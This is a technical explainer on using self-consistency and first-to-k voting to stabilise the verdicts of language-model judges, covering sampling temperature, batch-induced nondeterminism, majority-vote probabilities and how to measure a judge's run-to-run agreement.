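# Self-consistency and first-to-k voting for stabilising the judgements of language models

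## Why one verdict from a language-model judge is not enough

Self-consistency and first-to-k voting make the answers of a large language model (LLM) steadier by putting the same question to it several times. Self-consistency samples a number of answers, each with its own written reasoning, and returns the most common one. First-to-k voting samples answers until one has come up k times. These methods matter most to people who use LLMs to label or grade text, because an LLM can label the same text differently on different runs.

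An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to label, score or compare items, often the outputs of other models. LLM judges are popular because human rating is slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, which compare a text with reference texts, fail on open-ended work such as summaries and chat (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025, *Rating Roulette*). They now rank model outputs, help train other models and supply results for public leaderboards (Yagubyan, 2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*).

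The judge applies a written rule, the labelling criterion, to each item, and the label it returns from one call is the verdict. In one of Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiments, the criterion was factual consistency. The prompt listed five kinds of error, including contradictions and invented information, and the judge had to return 0 if a summary matched its source document and 1 if it did not.

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives medical advice, so it has a language-model judge return yes or no on the criterion "the reply gives medical advice". One reply, to a user with a three-day headache, mentions that many adults take ibuprofen for headaches, that people with stomach ulcers usually avoid it, and that a doctor should look at a headache that does not go away. The company sends this reply to the judge ten times with the same prompt and settings. Eight calls return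 yes and two return no.

The vote probability, p, is the chance that one call returns a given label for a given item, with model, prompt and settings fixed. It can't be observed directly, only estimated from repeated calls. Eight "yes" votes in ten calls give an estimate of 0.8 for "yes", but this is imprecise, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 0.44 to 0.97. The modal label is the one the judge would return most often over unlimited calls on the item, and it can still be wrong. In this example the modal label is very likely "yes", but the interval extends below 0.5, so ten calls are not quite enough to rule out "no".

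If p is 0.8, a single call returns "no" 20% of the time. Two separate calls agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so if the company labels this reply in March and again in April, with nothing changed, there is about a one in three chance that the labels will differ.

### How two identical calls come to differ

An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a score for every token it could produce next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those weights, in a process that *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice under the control of a setting, the temperature. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

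exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. A low temperature exaggerates the lead of the front-runner and a high one flattens it. Imagine a judge that answers with a single token and at temperature 1 gives yes a probability of 0.8, odds of 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, and yes comes up 94% of the time. At temperature 2 they shrink to 2 to 1. Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so by convention the program simply takes the likeliest token at every step. The value of p therefore belongs to the settings as much as to the model.

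Most judges write some reasoning before the verdict, which gives random sampling more opportunities to change the result. Each sampled token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. In one call on the headache reply, the judge may begin with the word "ibuprofen" and conclude that naming a drug is advice. In another, it may begin by noting that the reply never discusses this user's own case, and conclude that the reply does not give advice.

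A judge's scores vary more from run to run at higher temperatures. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which a judge scored each of 30 prompt-and-response pairs five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of an item's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The correlation between the judge's ranking of the items and their known order stayed near 0.88 at all three temperatures, but that ranking used the mean of each item's five scores, so it does not show that a single call at temperature 1 ranks items equally well.

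A judge's consistency also depends on the text it is judging. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a check on a Claude judge, run at its default temperature, that labelled chatbots' responses to prompts. For some prompts, a chatbot had given five byte-identical responses, so any difference in their labels had to come from the judge. The labels differed for 1 of 643 such prompts with one chatbot and for 9 of 154 (5.8%) with another.

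### Three causes of a doubtful verdict

A reader cannot tell from the eight-to-two count whether the two no votes on the headache reply came from random variation, a consistent error or a criterion that can be read in two ways.

Under random variation, the reply clearly deserves a yes, but a fifth of the reasoning paths reach the wrong verdict, for example by overlooking the sentence about ulcers. Taking the majority of three calls raises the probability of a yes from 0.8 to 0.896, because wrong votes rarely outnumber right ones even though each call is still as likely to be wrong.

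Now suppose that the company's criterion exempts general information like that on a medicine leaflet, so a doctor applying it labels the reply "no". The judge tends to count any mention of a drug as advice. Extra votes make this consistent error more likely. A single call gives the right label with probability 0.2, and the majority of three gives it with probability 0.104. Yagubyan measured this type of error in judges picking the better of two answers. Over 50 trials per question, with the order of the answers shuffled, GPT-4o-mini mostly chose whichever answer came first on 21 of 29 questions. Fifty votes did not cancel the preference because it affected every call.

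The last possibility is that the criterion allows two readings. The label is no if "medical advice" means a recommendation fitted to this person's condition, but yes if it means any statement a reader might act on in a matter of health. Two careful people could therefore disagree, which is known as rating indeterminacy. The judge's votes may then reflect how often each reading appears in its reasoning. A thousand calls would measure the split precisely, but they wouldn't show which reading the company intended, which only the company can settle.

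When Haldar and Hockenmaier used LLMs to judge summaries, they could not tell whether the unstable scores came from the models or from criteria such as "coherence", which may not be a well-defined task for anyone. Experts and the various LLM judges distributed their scores quite differently on the same criterion, so the researchers infer that each uses its own internal definition.

Repeated sampling can reduce only one of these causes, random variation. It also does not fix some problems that Yagubyan treats as separate layers of unreliability. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority outcome in 25% of the cases tested, and two judge models agreed on only 76% of questions. Because p refers to one model and one prompt, a company that keeps calling the same judge with the same prompt will not detect either problem.

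### Why temperature zero is no cure

In principle, setting the temperature to zero removes random variation. The same input should then always produce the same text, so one call per item would be enough.

However, temperature zero fixes one reasoning path, which may not be typical. Suppose the judge's reasoning on the headache reply can open in nine ways. One opening has probability 0.2 and always leads to no. The other eight have probability 0.1 each and always lead to yes. Under sampling, 80% of calls return yes. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely opening, so every call returns no. This verdict is repeatable, but it is the opposite of the most common verdict under sampling. Whether it is also wrong depends on the criterion, not on how repeatable it is.

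Haldar and Hockenmaier tested how turning off sampling affects accuracy. They had three open-weight models judge more than 5,000 summaries for factual consistency, with three sampled runs each at temperature 0.6, and also without sampling. They scored the judgements against human labels using balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries so that the more common kind does not dominate.

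| Judge | One sampled run (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Switching sampling off, by setting the temperature to zero, made the ratings repeatable but lowered agreement with people for all three judges. Agreement was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than with one sampled run, a difference no larger than the ordinary spread between runs, so it could be chance. It was 1.4 to 3.0 points lower than with the majority of three runs, though the majority requires three times as many calls. Temperature zero therefore did little harm as a replacement for a single sampled call, but it gave up the improvement that voting would have brought.

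*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the verdict at temperature zero with an average over all possible verdicts, weighted by the model's probability for each. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Lowering the temperature also does not fix a judge whose preferences are themselves inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures two such faults: unstable preferences within a pair of answers, and sets of preferences that fit no single ranking. Both measures barely changed between temperatures 0.1 and 0.9.

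Many hosted models no longer let developers choose the temperature. Google announced in its July 2026 developer documentation that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the temperature setting and that later generations will reject requests that include it. Google had already advised developers in its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* to keep the temperature at 1.0 because lower values could cause looping or weaker reasoning. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any value other than the default. Some openly downloadable models have a similar limit. In *SLMJury* (2026), the judges that always reason before answering could not produce valid output without sampling.

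Even where a hosted model allows a temperature of zero, its output may still vary. Anthropic warns in its reference page for the temperature setting that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Microsoft's *reproducible output* guidance gives a similar warning about fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, and adds that longer outputs generally vary more.

This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the machine adds from left to right, and to 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how this affects users. A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in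 which the chips add numbers. This shifts the token scores slightly, and where two tokens are almost level, the shift can change which one scores higher, after which the texts diverge.

The company requested 1,000 completions of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds to do a job that took the standard software 26 seconds.

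That experiment does not show how often labels change, because all eighty different texts might have ended in the same verdict. Yagubyan's experiment gives a rough estimate. It measured the flip rate, which is the share of repeated calls that depart from an item's most common verdict. The flip rates were 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature zero, compared with averages of about 13% and 14% at the default temperature. The order of the answers still changed between trials, so some of the remaining flips may come from that rather than from arithmetic.

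### Calls, rerun agreement and visible readings

Anyone who replaces the single verdict with a voting procedure has to weigh cost against rerun agreement, which is the chance that two independent runs of the whole procedure return the same label for an item. The cost depends on the number of calls, and three verdicts on each of 10,000 replies take 30,000 calls. For the headache reply, rerun agreement is 68% with one call and 81% with the majority of three.

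The third quantity is how many readings of the criterion the company can discover. If the no votes come from a narrower reading of "medical advice", the company can learn of it only if at least one no vote appears and someone reads the reasoning behind it. The probability of getting at least one no vote is 0.49 with three calls and 0.89 with ten.

Improving one of these quantities can worsen another. A model at temperature zero, on hardware that removes the batch effect, needs one call and reaches 100% rerun agreement, but it shows only one reading of the criterion however often the company repeats the run. A procedure that stops after three yes votes in a row also needs few calls. On the headache reply, it would stop at the third call about half the time, and the company would then have no sign that the judge ever returns no.

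## Sampling several reasoning paths and taking the most common answer

Researchers first proposed self-consistency for solving problems, not for judging text. In early 2022 the usual way to get an LLM through a problem with several steps was chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt shows a few worked examples, and the model then writes out its own steps before it answers. Developers ran this at temperature zero, a setting also called greedy decoding, and so got one reasoning path and one answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the prompt and replaced the single path with a vote:

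1. Prompt the model to write its reasoning before its answer.
2. Sample n outputs for the same prompt, independently of one another.
3. Extract the final answer from each output.
4. Discard the reasoning paths and count the answers.
5. Return the answer with the most votes.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" gives the example of a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM 540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled paths reached the correct answer of 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The method assumes that correct paths tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while mistaken paths lead to various wrong answers.

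The vote counts only final answers, so a path with faulty reasoning has the same weight as a sound one. When asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM produced a path that gave inaccurate populations for the two cities it compared but still reached the right answer, no.

### Adding up the paths that lead to one answer

Write x for the prompt, r for a reasoning path and a for a final answer. The probability that one call ends in a is the sum over every path that could lead there:

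P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r, a | x)

For a judge, this is the vote probability p of label a. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because the number of possible paths is practically unlimited, but sampling estimates it:

estimated P(a | x) = (number of the n outputs that end in a) / n

Self-consistency returns the answer for which this estimate is highest. Wang and colleagues call this step "marginalizing out" the reasoning paths, a statistical term for summing over a variable whose value does not matter.

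More samples improve the estimate but not the model. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, treat the vote share as a degree of confidence that the answer is right and split its expected squared error into two parts:

p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. For the headache reply, p = 0.8 for "yes". The first part is 0.016 with ten calls and 0.004 with forty. The number of calls does not affect the second part, which is 0.04 if "yes" is the correct label and 0.64 if it is wrong.

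The most probable reasoning path does not always lead to the most probable answer. In the earlier example of nine possible openings, the most likely opening led to "no", but the paths to "yes" had a combined probability of 0.8.

Greedy decoding picks the most likely next token, which does not always produce the most likely whole text, so Wang and colleagues also tried beam search in the original experiments. Beam search tracks several candidate texts at once and returns the most probable one it finds. On a set of algebra problems, widening the search from one candidate to ten lowered the accuracy of a small model, UL2-20B, from 23.6% to 16.1%. A vote over ten sampled paths reached 25.3%.

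### The original experiments

The best-known result comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. PaLM 540B solved 56.5% of them with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 sampled paths, averaged over ten runs of the whole procedure. The researchers sampled PaLM and GPT-3 at a temperature of 0.7 and two other models at 0.5, and found that the gain did not depend much on the exact settings. They advised users to start with five or ten paths, since accuracy levelled off quickly in most cases.

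Sampling also improved accuracy more than varying the prompt did. With LaMDA 137B, another Google model, the researchers put the worked examples in 40 different orders, generated one greedy answer for each order and took the most common one. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%. Sampling 40 reasoning paths from one prompt raised it to 27.7%.

Self-consistency improved accuracy less on yes-or-no questions, which are closer to a judge's work, than on GSM8K. PaLM's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of inference, and from 74.2% to 78.4% on BoolQ, a set of factual questions.

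Wang and colleagues tested on GSM8K whether voting improves when paths to which the model assigned higher probability count for more. Weighting each vote by the probability of its whole text cut accuracy from 74.4% with an unweighted vote to 59.9%. The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so long paths receive tiny weights regardless of their quality. After a correction for length, the weighted vote scored 74.1%, about the same as the unweighted vote, because the corrected probabilities hardly differed between paths.

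In a much larger test on newer models, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared plain voting with seven confidence-weighted methods on eight models and five benchmarks. Weighted voting was not significantly better than plain voting in any of the 280 combinations, and it chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. A judge can therefore do without token probabilities, which helps when a provider does not supply them.

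### What voting adds to recent models

PaLM got almost half of GSM8K wrong, which left many errors for voting to correct. Recent models make far fewer mistakes on tests of this kind. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave the admission test for American law schools to eight reasoning models, which generate a long internal chain of thought before they answer. Each model answered every question five times. On the 77 questions of the official April 2025 test, GPT-5 scored 97.4% both with its first answers and with the majority of five. Its few errors recurred in all five samples, so voting could not correct them.

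However, 97.4% of 77 questions means two errors, too few to support a general conclusion. Ku also ran the models on 1,037 older questions, where voting raised GPT-5 from 97.3% to 99.0%. It corrected 18 answers and made no correct answer wrong. GPT-5 had initially got about 28 questions wrong, so voting removed almost two thirds of its errors. Ku considers gains below two percentage points negligible in practice, which is reasonable for an exam score, but a company that labels 10,000 replies would get 170 more labels right with a gain of 1.7 points.

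The two smallest models gained more, 3.9 and 4.9 points on the same questions, but voting also made more of their correct answers wrong. For one of them, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the vote corrected 98 answers and replaced 58 correct answers with wrong ones.

*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) argues that the method is wasteful for strong models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one path to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen, at about fifteen times the cost of a single path. A second model chose the most consistent answer, so the experiment did not test vote counting alone. The method seems less wasteful with only three paths, which removed more than half of the errors, while the next twelve raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

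Althoubi shows that raw gains from voting can be misleading, using open models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the network. On mathematics problems, voting over eight samples instead of taking one added about 1.1 points for models that reasoned and 3.5 points for models that did not. In both groups, the gain equalled a quarter of the errors made with a single sample. The reasoning models gained fewer points because they made fewer errors to begin with.

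How much voting helps a judge therefore depends on how many errors it makes on the criterion and how many of those errors vary from call to call. The judges in Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment made far more errors than GPT-5 did here, and a majority vote of three improved every judge.

### From many possible answers to two labels

A model's wrong answers to a mathematics problem can differ from one another. Suppose a problem has five possible answers and the model produces 40 reasoning paths. Twelve paths end in the correct answer, and seven end in each of the four wrong ones. The vote returns the correct answer, although 70% of the paths are wrong. As *Odds Law* (2026) sets out, the correct answer only has to be more probable than each wrong answer and does not need a majority.

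When a judge answers only "yes" or "no", the wrong answers cannot be split among several labels. All 28 wrong paths would end in the same label, which would win by 28 votes to 12.

With two labels and an odd number of calls n, the probability that the majority is correct follows from the binomial distribution:

P(majority correct) = Σ_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j)

Here p is the chance that one call returns the correct label, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n calls do so. The formula goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on juries in the eighteenth century. It gives these values:

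| Chance that one call is correct | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.621 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.267 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.020 |

Voting helps only when p, the probability that a single call returns the correct label, exceeds one half, and it makes the result worse when p is below one half. Just above one half, accuracy improves slowly as calls are added. A majority vote over nine calls at p = 0.55 is less accurate than a single call at p = 0.8. With n fixed at nine, all nine calls are also made even when the first five verdicts agree and have already decided the majority, whereas first-to-k voting avoids the remaining four.

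These values apply to one item. Putting a judge's average accuracy into the formula is a mistake because p differs between items. For example, two judges might both be right 80% of the time. If the first has p = 0.8 on every item, a majority of three raises its accuracy to 89.6%. If the second is always right on 80% of the items and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 80% with any number of votes.

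Real judges fall between these extremes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports on a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, that checked coding agents' work against lists of requirements nine times. It was right in more than half of the calls on 80.2% of the requirements. On the other 19.8% it was right in fewer than half, so a majority vote would usually give the wrong answer.

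*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model with three prompt designs to classify speakers at city council meetings. Separately, the three versions were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. The formula, which assumes unrelated errors, gives a majority-vote accuracy of about 94%. The actual figure was 87.7%, because the three versions often failed on the same items.

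Adding labels does not guarantee that wrong answers will spread across them. On a science test with four options, two wrong answers to the same question would match one third of the time if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Althoubi found that they matched 61% of the time for a 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning and 74% with it. A judge that chooses between "yes", "no" and "unclear" may likewise make nearly all of its errors by picking the same label. A vote on scores treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5, which is a reason to consider averaging the scores instead.

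### Setting up the vote

To count votes correctly, a program must treat equivalent verdicts as the same answer. If it compares the raw strings, it will count "Yes", "yes." and "YES" as three different answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had their judges return the verdict in JSON, a fixed data format, and ignored capitalisation when they read "true" or "false". Without such cleaning, the errors can be large. In Althoubi's data, one model appeared to give 20 distinct answers on a test with four options, but only four once the program excluded responses that matched none of the options.

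Some calls will return no usable verdict because the model declines, breaks the format or reaches its length limit. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, made five successive attempts to extract an answer from each response. These succeeded for 99.5% of one model's responses and 98.6% of another's, and the rest were excluded from the vote. Excluding them is better than counting each as a "no", which would treat a formatting fault as evidence about the item.

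Dropping invalid responses is harmless only if they are a random selection, and they may not be. Althoubi found that responses without a recognisable answer were longer than the others. If a judge reaches the length limit more often when reasoning towards "no", dropping the unfinished responses favours "yes". The company should therefore record how many valid votes each item received, and raise the length limit or fix the prompt if some items lose many votes. Replacing each invalid response with a new one keeps the number of votes constant but does not remove this bias.

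Lost votes can also produce ties, even with an odd number of calls. Bahuguna broke ties alphabetically, which was neutral for the letters of a multiple-choice test but would turn every tie from a yes-or-no judge into a "no". The company can avoid this by making an extra call or referring the case to a person, provided that it sets the rule before it sees the votes.

The binomial formula also assumes that calls on the same item are independent, so each vote needs a separate request with no earlier verdicts in its context. If the company asks for ten verdicts in one response, the model generates the second with the first already in its context, and the ten votes may carry little more information than one. A cache that returns a stored response to a repeated request has the same effect. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) notes that correlation between calls reduces the gain from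 a majority vote. The prompt must also stay the same across calls, and Bahuguna compared digital fingerprints of the prompts to confirm that they matched byte for byte.

#### Reasoning before the verdict

In a structured output format, the reasoning field should come before the label field. If the verdict comes first, the explanation after it cannot influence it, and the n samples are n draws of a single word instead of n reasoning paths.

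Reasoning before answering may not improve the verdict. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was right 84.8% of the time when it answered directly and 79.1% when it reasoned first. A vote over several reasoned answers was right 86.3% of the time, slightly better than answering directly.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that most judge models became less consistent when the prompt forbade an explanation before the verdict. On this measure, Qwen3-30B did 52% worse on the harder comparisons, while some of the strongest models held steady or improved. In Ku's experiment, switching off internal reasoning lowered GPT-5's accuracy on the older questions from 98.8% to 95.5%. Claude Opus 4 lost accuracy almost entirely in logical reasoning and hardly at all in reading comprehension. A judge may therefore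 need less reasoning for criteria that involve spotting something stated in the text than for those that require an inference.

Whether a judge reasons at all seems to matter more than how much it reasons. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low and medium reasoning effort in ten recent models that judged whether an answer was correct, and found no effect on accuracy or leniency. The task was easy, since the judges saw the right answer and were correct 96.5% of the time on average. For 553 of the 600 items, the reference label was the verdict that at least 90% of the judge configurations agreed on, so the experiment could hardly detect an error that most of them shared. The result supports using lower effort for simple checks against a known answer, but it is weak evidence about disputed criteria, such as those for medical advice.

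Step four of the algorithm ignores the reasoning when counting votes, but the company should still store it so that someone can examine the "no" votes on the headache reply. Several providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave Ku only a summary of the internal reasoning, so a judge prompt should ask for a short written justification as well as the label.

### Universal Self-Consistency for free-form answers

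Exact counting fails when every answer is worded differently, as with summaries or written critiques. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, replaced the count with another call to the model. They put all the sampled responses into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one.

With eight responses per question, this method nearly matched ordinary voting on tasks where both could be used. PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% with ordinary voting and 85.7% with greedy decoding. On open-ended questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, where votes could not be counted, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.1% to 67.7%. But accuracy on GSM8K fell when the prompt held 16 responses, which the researchers attribute to the length of the prompt and the model's imperfect counting.

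Later results on short answers are less favourable to Universal Self-Consistency. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, tested ten responses per question on six short-answer benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 72.2% with a plain count and 67.7% with Universal Self-Consistency, but the gap was only 0.2 points for a 70-billion-parameter model. Asking the model to choose a response also added between 7% and 18% to the running time. Oh and Lee's alternative compares numerical representations of the responses instead. It came within 0.3 points of the plain count on short answers and added less than 1% to the running time, but it requires access to the model's internal computations, which hosted services do not normally give.

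For a judge that returns labels, a plain count is at least as accurate as Universal Self-Consistency, takes less compute, and avoids an extra model call whose output could itself vary. Universal Self-Consistency is relevant when the output is a written assessment with no label to count. Even then, a company can often use a plain count by asking the judge to end each assessment with a label.

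## Measuring how often a judge disagrees with itself

Before choosing a voting rule, the company needs to measure how unstable its judge is on the company's own material, which it can do with a small pilot. The company draws a random sample of chatbot replies from its logs, sends each one to the judge several times with nothing changed, and stores every verdict along with its reasoning. The sample should come from the replies that the judge will label in use, because instability differs so much between kinds of item that hand-picked hard cases would give a misleading average.

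### Keeping the judge the same

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a judge as a combination of six components: the exact version of the model, the chat template that wraps the prompt, the labelling criterion, the sampling settings, the parser that extracts the verdict, and the system that serves the model. Changing any of them creates a different judge, and the pilot's results may not apply to it. If the judge compares two answers, their order must also stay fixed. If the order were shuffled, a judge that always picks the answer shown first would favour each answer about half the time, even though its rule isn't random.

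Caching can make a judge look steadier than it is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, switched off response caching before repeating their calls. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, did not, and warns that occasional stored responses may have lowered the measured instability. Ayyagari suggests adding a meaningless unique string to each prompt. Switching the cache off is better where the provider allows it, because a unique string makes every prompt slightly different.

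Judges can often fail to give a verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of one judge's outputs contained no verdict, mostly because the text hit the length limit first. A required output format later cut the failures to 0.2% or less.

### Three measures on one table of votes

Suppose the company sends five replies to the judge five times each.

| Reply | Verdicts | Flip rate | Share of pairs that agree |
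|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, yes, yes, yes, yes | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | yes, yes, no, yes, yes | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | no, yes, no, no, yes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | no, no, no, no, no | 0 | 1.0 |
| E | no, no, no, no, no | 0 | 1.0 |
| All | 11 yes, 14 no | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The flip rate is the share of calls that differ from the most common verdict. For reply C, three calls returned no and two returned yes, so the flip rate is 2/5.

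Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of calls on an item that give the same verdict. Five calls make ten pairs, and with four yes verdicts on reply B, six of them match, so its agreement is 0.60. The average over all items, 0.80 here, estimates the rerun agreement of a procedure that makes one call per item.

Some authors, including Ayyagari, use "flip rate" for the share of pairs that disagree. By that definition, the table's flip rate is 0.20, not 0.12. An item with p = 0.8 has a flip rate of 0.32 under this definition and 0.2 under the other, so published figures are comparable only if they use the same definition.

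With few calls, the measured flip rate is also too low on average, because a small sample tends to make the most common verdict look more dominant than it is. If the judge is equally likely to return yes or no, the true flip rate is 0.5, but the average measured value is 0.25 with three calls, 0.31 with five and 0.38 with ten. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* proves that the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of calls. Pairwise agreement has no such bias, even with two calls per item, so it is the better measure for a small pilot.

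Neither measure allows for agreement by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of a task in which one label applies 95% of the time. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance. Chance-corrected measures rescale the result:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

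Krippendorff's alpha, a common version, defines chance agreement as the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the whole table match. In this table, that probability is (11 × 10 + 14 × 13) / (25 × 24) = 0.487, so alpha is (0.80 − 0.487) / (1 − 0.487) = 0.61. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that verdicts on the same item match no more often than verdicts on different items. Researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.8.

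Alpha can be misleading when one label is rare. Suppose the judge returns no on all five calls for 24 replies, and returns yes once and no four times for a 25th. Pairwise agreement is 98.4%, but alpha is exactly 0. The company would know that its labels rarely change, but not whether the judge can recognise medical advice consistently. It should therefore report both figures, along with the number of yes and no verdicts.

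### How unstable published judges are

Yagubyan provides the most detailed record of repeated verdicts on single items. The study used 29 tasks from ten categories, such as coding, writing and ethics. For each task, GPT-4o-mini and a second small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same two responses 50 times at the default temperature and could declare a tie.

The mean flip rate was 13.6% across the two judges, but most of the instability came from a minority of questions. The median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. For each judge, 8 of the 29 questions had a flip rate above 20%, while 8 questions for one judge and 10 for the other had no flips. The highest rate was 56%, and a rate above 50% was possible only because "tie" was a third label. The unstable categories also differed between judges, with GPT-4.1-mini flipping 27% of the time on ethics questions, where GPT-4o-mini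 never flipped.

Yagubyan underestimates how many evaluations would change on a rerun, putting it at about one in seven. The flip rate measures how often a call differs from the most common verdict. A rerun compares two calls, and either may differ from that verdict. With two labels, a mean flip rate of 13.6% implies that two calls disagree on 13.6% to 23.5% of items, depending on how evenly the flips are spread across them.

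To find out how many votes are enough, Yagubyan drew smaller sets of votes at random from the 50 and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. One call matched 86.6% of the time. Three calls were enough for 90% on average, and 11 for 95%. The paper's abstract gives 15 calls as the figure for high-variance questions, but in the detailed results, 15 calls reached only 90% on the 15 questions with flip rates of 10% or more, and even 50 calls did not reach 95%. The test measures only agreement with the 50-vote majority, which may be wrong.

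The two judges also scored each response by itself from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The average scores of the two competing responses differed by 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. A single score had a 95% margin of error of 1.2 points, which is too large to tell responses this close apart.

These figures are not necessarily typical of all judges. They come from only 29 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for each judge's mean flip rate runs from about 8% to 20%. Yagubyan chose closely matched responses, which are harder to tell apart than randomly selected ones. Both judges came from one provider, and GPT-4o-mini was comparing its own responses with those of GPT-4o. Some of the flips also come from shuffling the order of the responses.

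Haldar and Hockenmaier measured alpha over three identical runs of each of their three open-weight judges. On the factual consistency of summaries, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot conversations or declares a tie, it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively. Even Qwen 3 returned the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench items. Using up to ten runs made no significant difference, as expected, because extra runs only make the estimate of alpha more precise.

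Newer judges at temperature zero are far more consistent. Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three to five times per item. Self-agreement averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers. The researchers also suppressed internal reasoning in models that have it, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the settings. Qwen 3 8B was one of the most consistent judges, at 0.992, but it favoured one answer position more strongly than any other judge tested.

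Ayyagari's results show how much judges on the same platform can differ in self-consistency. Four judges compared ten models' responses to 500 Arena-Hard prompts against a fixed baseline, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature zero. Two calls on the same comparison disagreed 4.9% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

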